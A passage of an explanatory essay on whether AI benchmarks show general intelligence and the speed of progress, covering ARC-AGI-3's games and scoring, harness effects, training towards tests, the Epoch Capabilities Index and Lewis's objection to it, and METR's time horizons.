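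The broad gains are some, but not strong, evidence of a common cause. OpenAI chose those tests, and it says Astra's training included targeted work on professional environments. A company that trains a model on 20 kinds of task may improve it on all 20 without improving its general ability. An index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2 between the two models.

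Training towards tests almost certainly happens. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the older ARC tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet designed the puzzles to defeat memorisation, and ARC Prize keeps the ones it uses for official scores private. But a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until it has covered most kinds of puzzle that could come up. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that something like this has happened, on purpose or not. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, even though ARC Prize had given it the grids as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours.

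Fresh questions can help show how much training towards a test inflates a model's score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so training data may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the original scores were a poor guide to how either model would perform on unfamiliar software. They also understated the gap between the models, since Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol on the fresh flaws. One model can therefore be a real improvement on another even if training towards a test has inflated both scores.

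The remaining question is how well models learn. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on what is correct. The paper describes it as strange that a machine's reasoning depends so much on its knowledge, when human reasoning does not. This overstates how well people reason about things they know nothing about, but the models did fail on unfamiliar tasks. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored below 1%. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The next level required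 pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

Training could still improve a model's ability to learn, as schools try to do with children. Having a skill is different from being able to acquire one, but a higher score could reflect either. Distinguishing between them requires a test made up of problems that are new to the model.

### Not proof, or not evidence

A high test score can be evidence of general intelligence without proving it. People who argue that high scores don't prove general intelligence often wrongly conclude that they are no evidence of it at all.

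Suppose a truly general system would pass some test 95% of the time, and a narrow system would pass it 60% of the time if its maker had drilled it on that test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by 95/60, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. If drilling hardly helps and a narrow system passes only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19. On the first test, where drilling helps, the general system fails 5% of the time and the narrow one 40%, so a failure cuts the odds to an eighth of what they were. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it, and a critic can consistently treat a low score as strong evidence against generality and a high score as only weak evidence for it.

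This matters for the charge that critics move the goalposts by announcing that a test shows what AI lacks, then losing interest in it when AI passes. Replacing a test that models have passed is fine, as long as one acknowledges the pass as progress. Some of ARC Prize's statements invite the charge. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, its 2026 account of how people do at the games, declares "We do not yet have AGI" and calls the human results "the receipt". Its paper says that the gap between AI and people is a moving target that needs new tests as models improve. But ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's result it called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation.

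The Forum essay makes a weaker argument. It says that no result on the ARC tests, even 100%, would show that a system is AGI, which is defensible. But it also cites the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, "mostly just a flat line", as a reason to doubt that AI was getting better at the tasks that were hard for it. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on that test. Anyone who lowered their estimate of AI progress because of the flat line ought to raise it again, though perhaps not fully, given what the ARC-AGI-3 paper says about training on similar puzzles.

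### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly in response to that training. It consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public and the rest private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help little. They also checked that the games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

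The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so at least in principle, practice on the public games should not be enough to do well on the private ones.

ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level it takes the number of actions a human needed, divides it by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

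A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human is capped. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for as long as its maker will pay for. The rule is meant to stop a program from winning by trying everything, and to measure how much experience a player needs before it understands a game.

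The claim that "humans score 100%" is easy to misread. ARC Prize paid members of the public to play games they had never seen at a testing centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It kept a game if at least two of them finished it, which is all "100% solvable by humans" means. Of the 342 attempts ARC Prize lists for the public games, 145, or 42%, ended with the player completing the game. All ten players beat one of the games, while only two of 14 beat another. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so people who got stuck have no effect on it. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level of every game, which hardly any single person would do. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

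### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date of result, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

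The highest scores from July onwards are from ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, and the standard-harness figures for October and November are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The March score, from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reflects a rule change. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median because a single lucky run could distort the comparison. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it doesn't explain the later rise.

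The gap between the two columns comes from how much the model could remember. In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games, and it reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

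OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his proposed rule, which allows general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes two results. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", which lets it keep its reasoning. Across OpenAI's settings for how much the model thinks, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness.

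The higher score is better for comparing AI with people, because the human testers kept their train of thought between moves and most would have done badly otherwise. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to win using only its notes.

Harnesses built for the test can raise scores sharply, but the gains may not carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University wrote one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game they hadn't seen, but on another unseen game the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and then use it to plan. They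 report scores of about 99% from models that struggled under official conditions, but only on the public games. They also reran the games that went badly with another model and kept the better score. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

Purpose-built systems have also done well on hidden games. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required entrants to run their systems without internet access on limited hardware, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a freely available model and a single graphics card. Its agents try a few moves, write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save useful scripts for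 later. Frieder credits the result to many small engineering choices. Nobody would call this system AGI, so its score clearly shows that a high mark on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of general intelligence.

The same score means more from Astra, because OpenAI's adapter wasn't made for these games. It is less clear what OpenAI trained the model on. ARC Prize can control the harness, but it can't stop a company from generating thousands of similar games and training on them. Such training would explain why three companies went from below 10% to above 95% within months just as well as a general advance would. But the private games differ from anything public, and the way Astra played looks a lot like learning. It invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a module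 for combat when guards appeared, and then added another to predict the guards' patrols.

Results from other models do support the sceptics about the older tests. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that models have to explore. A DeepSeek model from October scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Very little of what these models had learned from static puzzles carried over to the games.

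### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

With its reasoning retained, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. It found instead that models tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

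In April the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "well outside our reach". By December the emphasis had shifted from adapting to inventing. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

ARC Prize withholds the word AGI because the games have a small, fixed format, always respond in the same way to the same move, and each have a definite goal. Most of life isn't like that. For example, a teacher with a difficult class gets no signal that the work is complete.

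ARC Prize's definition compares an AI's efficiency with a human's, so it should specify what "efficiently" measures. The test counts actions, and by that count Astra is ahead of people. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. Cost is arguably not part of intelligence, and the price of a given level of AI performance may well fall, but for now the comparison depends on which measure is used.

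Astra's result removes one of the best arguments that models lacked general intelligence, that they couldn't learn a simple game without instructions. It doesn't show that they can learn everything a person can.

### From exam questions to open problems

Humanity's Last Exam tests the expert knowledge that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, with about 2,500 questions written by specialists on subjects from classics to chemistry. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

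Part of that rise is an artefact of how the test was built and run. The organisers had rejected questions that the leading models of the day could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and Fable 5.2 could use tools, whereas the models in the original paper could not. But tools alone could not raise a score from 8% to 74% on questions like these. Phan and colleagues had warned that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but would not, by itself, suggest AGI.

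The exam also ranks models differently from ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 57.2% on the exam, with tools, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6%, but Opus 5 scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The two tests evidently measure different things, which is a good reason not to treat either as a measure of general intelligence. A model that does well on both, as Fable 5.2 does, is therefore harder to dismiss as narrow.

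Exam questions have known answers that a model may have read, a weakness that open problems avoid. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks. Astra launched in September with two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, in a term that nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

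The more famous results followed quickly. OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution, published on 8 September, was for the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

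The models can't have memorised these proofs, since none existed before, so the proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models only recombine solutions from their training data. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI progress is confined to checkable tasks. Mathematics meets both conditions that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper set for domains that reasoning models can automate, because it has an enormous written literature and an exact standard of correctness. Somebody had also stated each problem precisely before the models began. Faisal reports that ARC Prize described 2026 as the year AI showed it could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them.

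How much of the insight came from the machines is also partly in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration, and OpenAI says only that Astra "helped" with the smaller prime gaps. Companies announce their successes, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed.

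We would assume that a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis was generally intelligent and could also learn to drive, run a meeting or look after a child, because those abilities usually go together in people. In a model, each of them needs to be checked. The proof would not even raise a model's score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because mathematics is worth 10% of the total and GPT-5 already had the full 10% in 2025.

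## Whether the speed of progress can be measured

A higher test score usually means a better model, whether or not it means progress toward general intelligence. But claims that AI is slowing down or speeding up are about how much better each model is than the one before, which test scores may not show. Both sides tend to plot scores against time and treat the slope as the speed of progress. This works only if each additional point represents the same amount of improvement.

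### What a scale needs before it can show speed

Measurement scales differ in how much arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is as large a change as warming from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

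To say that progress is getting faster or slower is to compare a recent gain with an earlier one, which requires at least an interval scale. An interval scale also supports the claim that the pace has doubled, since a temperature rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 wherever the zero is set, but calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale.

A model that scores 20% on a benchmark has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 10%, but that doesn't mean it has twice the ability, which is what most people care about. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. Lewis, who wrote the essay as a contractor for the research group Forethought, adds that the same rise in score can matter a lot or hardly at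 all. An autopilot that is right 90% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 80% of the time, and only the last fraction of a per cent makes it safe, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate.

Suppose a company releases five models, a year apart, that score 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the same test. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a score of 90% gives odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

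| Model | Score | Log-odds | Odds | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.2 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.43 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Progress looks | Steady | Slowest in the middle | Faster and faster | Slower and slower |

All the columns are calculated correctly and rank the models in the same order, but the right one to use depends on what the model is for. If a person has to correct every wrong answer, the plain score is a decent scale, since each new model saves the same number of corrections. If an agent works through a chain of equally hard steps and has to stop at its first mistake, the odds of a correct answer are a better scale, because they equal the average number of steps the agent completes before it fails. The same five models could therefore show steady progress in the first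 use and accelerating progress in the second.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most serious attempt to build a proper scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks so that researchers can compare models over periods in which any one benchmark would saturate. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers helped write. The method adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

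The index rests on one equation:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope controls how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a programming test, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

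Epoch can't measure capability (C), difficulty (D) or slope (a) directly, so its software searches for the values that together best predict the scores. Each model's estimated capability depends on the difficulty of the benchmarks it does well on, and each benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on the capability of the models that do badly on it. The software can estimate both because many models have taken some of the same tests. For example, suppose every slope is 1. If model A gets 50% in algebra and 27% in geometry, the geometry test must be one unit harder. If model B takes only the geometry test and gets 50%, B must be one unit more capable than A. The equation then predicts that B would get 73% in algebra. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, for which they had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. They gave the software no release dates, so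 the method doesn't assume any trend over time.

The zero and the unit of the scores are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. If the equation is right, the index is an interval scale, like Celsius, so equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Percentage comparisons are still meaningless. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 150°C is not 15% hotter than 130°C.

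The S-shaped curve sets the intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. With a straight line, those gains would be in the ratio 23 to 15 to 7. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and it predicted held-back scores about as well as the curve did (the line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the curve for 86.4%). The data therefore don't show which is right, and the two differ most for scores near the top, where the newest models are.

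A single number also leaves out what each model is particularly good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on real programming problems and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

### How a saturated test imitates a slowdown

The same equation shows why a single benchmark is a poor guide to the speed of progress. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that when a test's questions are all about equally hard, its scores respond strongly to changes in capability, but only within a narrow range of capability. In the table below, an imaginary series of models gains exactly 10 ECI points every year. The equation predicts their scores using the slopes and difficulties that Epoch gives for ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

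| Year | Capability | Steep benchmark (slope 0.21) | Shallow benchmark (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 1% | 16% |
| 2 | 135 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 4 | 155 | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 165 | 98% | 83% |
| 6 | 175 | 100% | 91% |

The steep benchmark shows almost no progress for a year, then two years of very rapid progress, and then a halt, although the actual pace of progress did not change in this way. The shallow benchmark is more accurate, but even its yearly gain falls from 19 points to 9.

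Benchmark scores can climb from near the bottom to near the top very quickly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath early in 2026, and The Decoder later reported a score of 88% for the company's Claude Fable 5. Newer models can gain at most 12 more points on that tier, and fewer if some of its questions are faulty. The rise may also overstate how much progress sped up, because when a model is on the steep part of a benchmark's score curve, it can gain 40 points in a year without improving any faster than before.

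A real slowdown would appear on tests that still leave models much room to improve. If gains shrink on an old benchmark while models keep improving on a harder one, saturation of the old benchmark is the more likely explanation. The case for a slowdown is much stronger if gains shrink on both and the best scores on the harder test are still far from the maximum.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

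Ho and colleagues found that the best score on the index rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, they wrongly found an acceleration 38% of the time. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the odds of one by a factor of only about 2.6.

Epoch AI's more careful attempt, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), covers four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML.

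For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend line to the data from 2023 onwards. One was a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line with a bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five were curves that keep getting steeper, from a very gentle speed-up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

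A flexible curve will nearly always fit the past better than a stiff one, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted models they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date and measured the curve's errors on later releases, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. Epoch had decided beforehand to rely mainly on predictions for the six months after each cutoff. It also selected the data in four ways, such as using only models that set a record, or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

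Three of the four measures had sped up. Across those three, the pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. If that model is right, AI progress sped up once, around the end of 2024, and has continued at the new pace since. But several of the steepening curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch can't rule out that progress is still accelerating. Forecasts would then differ greatly, because a hyperbola rises to infinity instead of continuing in a straight line.

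Progress on the WeirdML benchmark did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

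Epoch itself cautions that the other three measures consist mostly of verifiable programming and mathematics tasks, which companies have deliberately targeted in training. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up at all. The measures also overlap, since the mathematics tests that Epoch used for its separate index are also in the ECI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

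Another limitation of the test is that none of its eight candidates flattens gradually, as the S-shaped curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits to METR's data does. Epoch designed the test to learn whether progress had accelerated. The result is good evidence against a slowdown between 2024 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether a plateau was about to begin.

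### Lewis's objection to the index

All of this assumes that an ECI point represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that it doesn't, or at least that nobody can know whether it does. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where test designers decide by convention how scores spread around the average. Going from 85 to 100 is then the same increase as going from 130 to 145 by definition, which isn't evidence about people's intelligence. The logistic curve sets the ECI's intervals in much the same way.

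Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve matters very much by itself. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the familiar graph looks similar even when one discards the intervals between models. The more damaging objection is about the benchmarks. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark separated models more finely than the last, scores would keep rising quickly and the graph could stay straight. The equation estimates a slope for every benchmark, so in principle it can detect this, but only if every benchmark follows exactly the same S-shape, shifted or stretched. Lewis calls that assumption dubious, and without it the scores determine only the order of the models.

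People design new benchmarks to tell apart the models they expect to see soon. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, about when companies introduced models trained for those skills. An index that adds such tests can start rising faster even if no single ability is improving faster. For example, if models steadily gain eight points a year in reasoning and two in everything else, an index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight will rise by 3.5 points a year. If new tests raise that weight to three-quarters, the index will rise by 6.5 points a year.

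Lewis looked for signs of this in Epoch's data. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls all the slopes towards zero. The other measures are fairly consistent with this explanation. WeirdML, which showed no bend, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. The mathematics index contains one test from before 2024, whose slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer tests. Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's time horizons, and if it is right, the measures agree because they share a flaw.

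### How strong the objection is

Lewis concedes in the essay's footnotes that this evidence is "far from conclusive", because it shows only that the data are consistent with the theory. The data would look the same if newer benchmarks really were steeper and the equation had allowed for it correctly. They might also look the same because the software underestimates the slope of very easy and very hard tests, since most of the models in the data have middling to high capability and their scores on those tests bunch near 100% or 0. The analysis was also quick. Lewis split the benchmarks into those released before and after the start of 2024, looked up missing release dates online, and didn't calculate the index separately for older and newer benchmarks, which would be the most direct check (although there may be too little data for it).

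Ho and colleagues had already run two relevant checks. First, they calculated the index 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and the pace of progress barely changed. This suggests that no single benchmark skews the result, but the check can't detect a fault that most of the newer benchmarks share. Second, they compared benchmarks on which leading companies publish their scores with benchmarks that the companies ignore. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress and could be due to chance. So companies don't seem to have inflated the index much by training for particular tests. This doesn't address Lewis's worry, though, because a benchmark that no company trained for can still favour reasoning.

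Looking at companies separately gives some evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In November 2026 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. If steeper benchmarks had merely stretched the upper part of the scale, Anthropic's models should have seemed to speed up at about the same time as OpenAI's, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index in mid-2024. A tilt towards reasoning is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had reasoning models first and would have benefited first. The scores for each company are sparse and noisy, so this evidence is useful but not conclusive.

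Jean-Stanislas Denain, a co-author of the original method, commented on a draft of Lewis's essay, though he didn't necessarily agree with it. Three months after the essay appeared, Epoch changed how it calculates the index. The new version gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It still assumes the same logistic curve for every benchmark, so it doesn't address Lewis's main complaint. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside project, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. That could help with the tilt, but somebody would still have to decide how much each ability counts before saying whether AI as a whole had sped up.

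The disagreement affects ordinary judgements, such as which new GPT model was the bigger advance. When Ho and colleagues include older models in their calculations, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that people got used to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few benchmarks cover it. Lewis argues more simply that the sizes of these steps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match what people felt.

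Lewis seems right that the index can't prove AI sped up in 2024, but there is much less support for the suggestion that the whole bend is an artefact. Even if it were, that wouldn't show that AI has hit a wall, because the same distortions can hide an acceleration. If new benchmarks cover ever wider ranges of ability, a real take-off will look like a straight line.

### What the order of models can still show

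Even if the index is reliable only for ranking models, it is enough to rule out a literal wall, because new models still beat old ones. Epoch can attach probabilities to such comparisons. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. A different choice of tests could easily reverse the order of models as close as Astra and Opus 5.5.

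Rescaling capability doesn't change the time between two events either, so it still makes sense to say that one company matched another's model seven months later, or that a model reached a promised score a year late. Of the four claims people make when they say AI is slowing down, the one about missed dates therefore needs only an ordinal scale.

A ranking of models doesn't show how fast they are improving. Counting how often a new model takes first place mostly measures how companies schedule their releases. A company with a much better model could release it all at once, which would raise the count by one, or release the same improvement in 100 small steps, which could raise it by up to 100.

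Lewis allows for something between an order and an interval scale, because people can often rank gaps without being able to measure them. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the gap with North Korea is clearly larger. Similarly, we can be fairly confident that AI improved more between 2020 and 2026 than between the last two releases of any one company. But most arguments about a slowdown depend on much finer distinctions, such as whether the pace has doubled. Lewis advises asking narrower questions where possible. For instance, someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at incidents and insurance premiums.

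### The index since April 2026

Since Epoch's test in April, the best score has kept rising, and lately it has risen faster.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure is from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The Fable 5 figure is from the news site ProPakistani, which put the model one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The last two figures are from Bogaart and colleagues.

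The apparent speed depends heavily on the dates compared. The first 20 points took 14 months, or about 17 a year. Someone comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5 in June 2026 would have found a gain of 11 points in ten months, or about 13 a year, and could have concluded that progress was slowing. The next 13 points took only five months, or about 31 a year. Over the whole period since GPT-5, the rate was about 19 a year, slightly faster than in the first 14 months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so the pace between any two neighbouring models in the table means very little.

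Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but that this is "just one data point". A second point in the same direction would be more persuasive. METR separately found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, but this finding isn't quite a second point, because it is also a trend on an index built from benchmarks.

The index is weakest at the top of its scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because newer benchmarks can take over as models approach the maximum score on older ones. This holds only while there are enough tests on which the best models get middling scores. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues warned that the index probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few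 models have done well on them yet.

The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a model with a perfect score would need infinite capability. Epoch avoids this by treating 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that capability estimates depend heavily on this choice. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. That 11-point difference is about eight months of progress at the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect on a model's overall score is smaller because the index combines many benchmarks, but it grows as models approach perfect scores on more of them.

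METR reports the same difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

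## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of human work, which are easier for non-specialists to understand than points on a capability index. Its growth is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Hours are easy to compare with a working day, but how meaningful that comparison is depends on how METR calculates the time horizon.

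### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks of very different lengths. One of the shortest takes three seconds and is to pick out the command-line script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores all the tasks.

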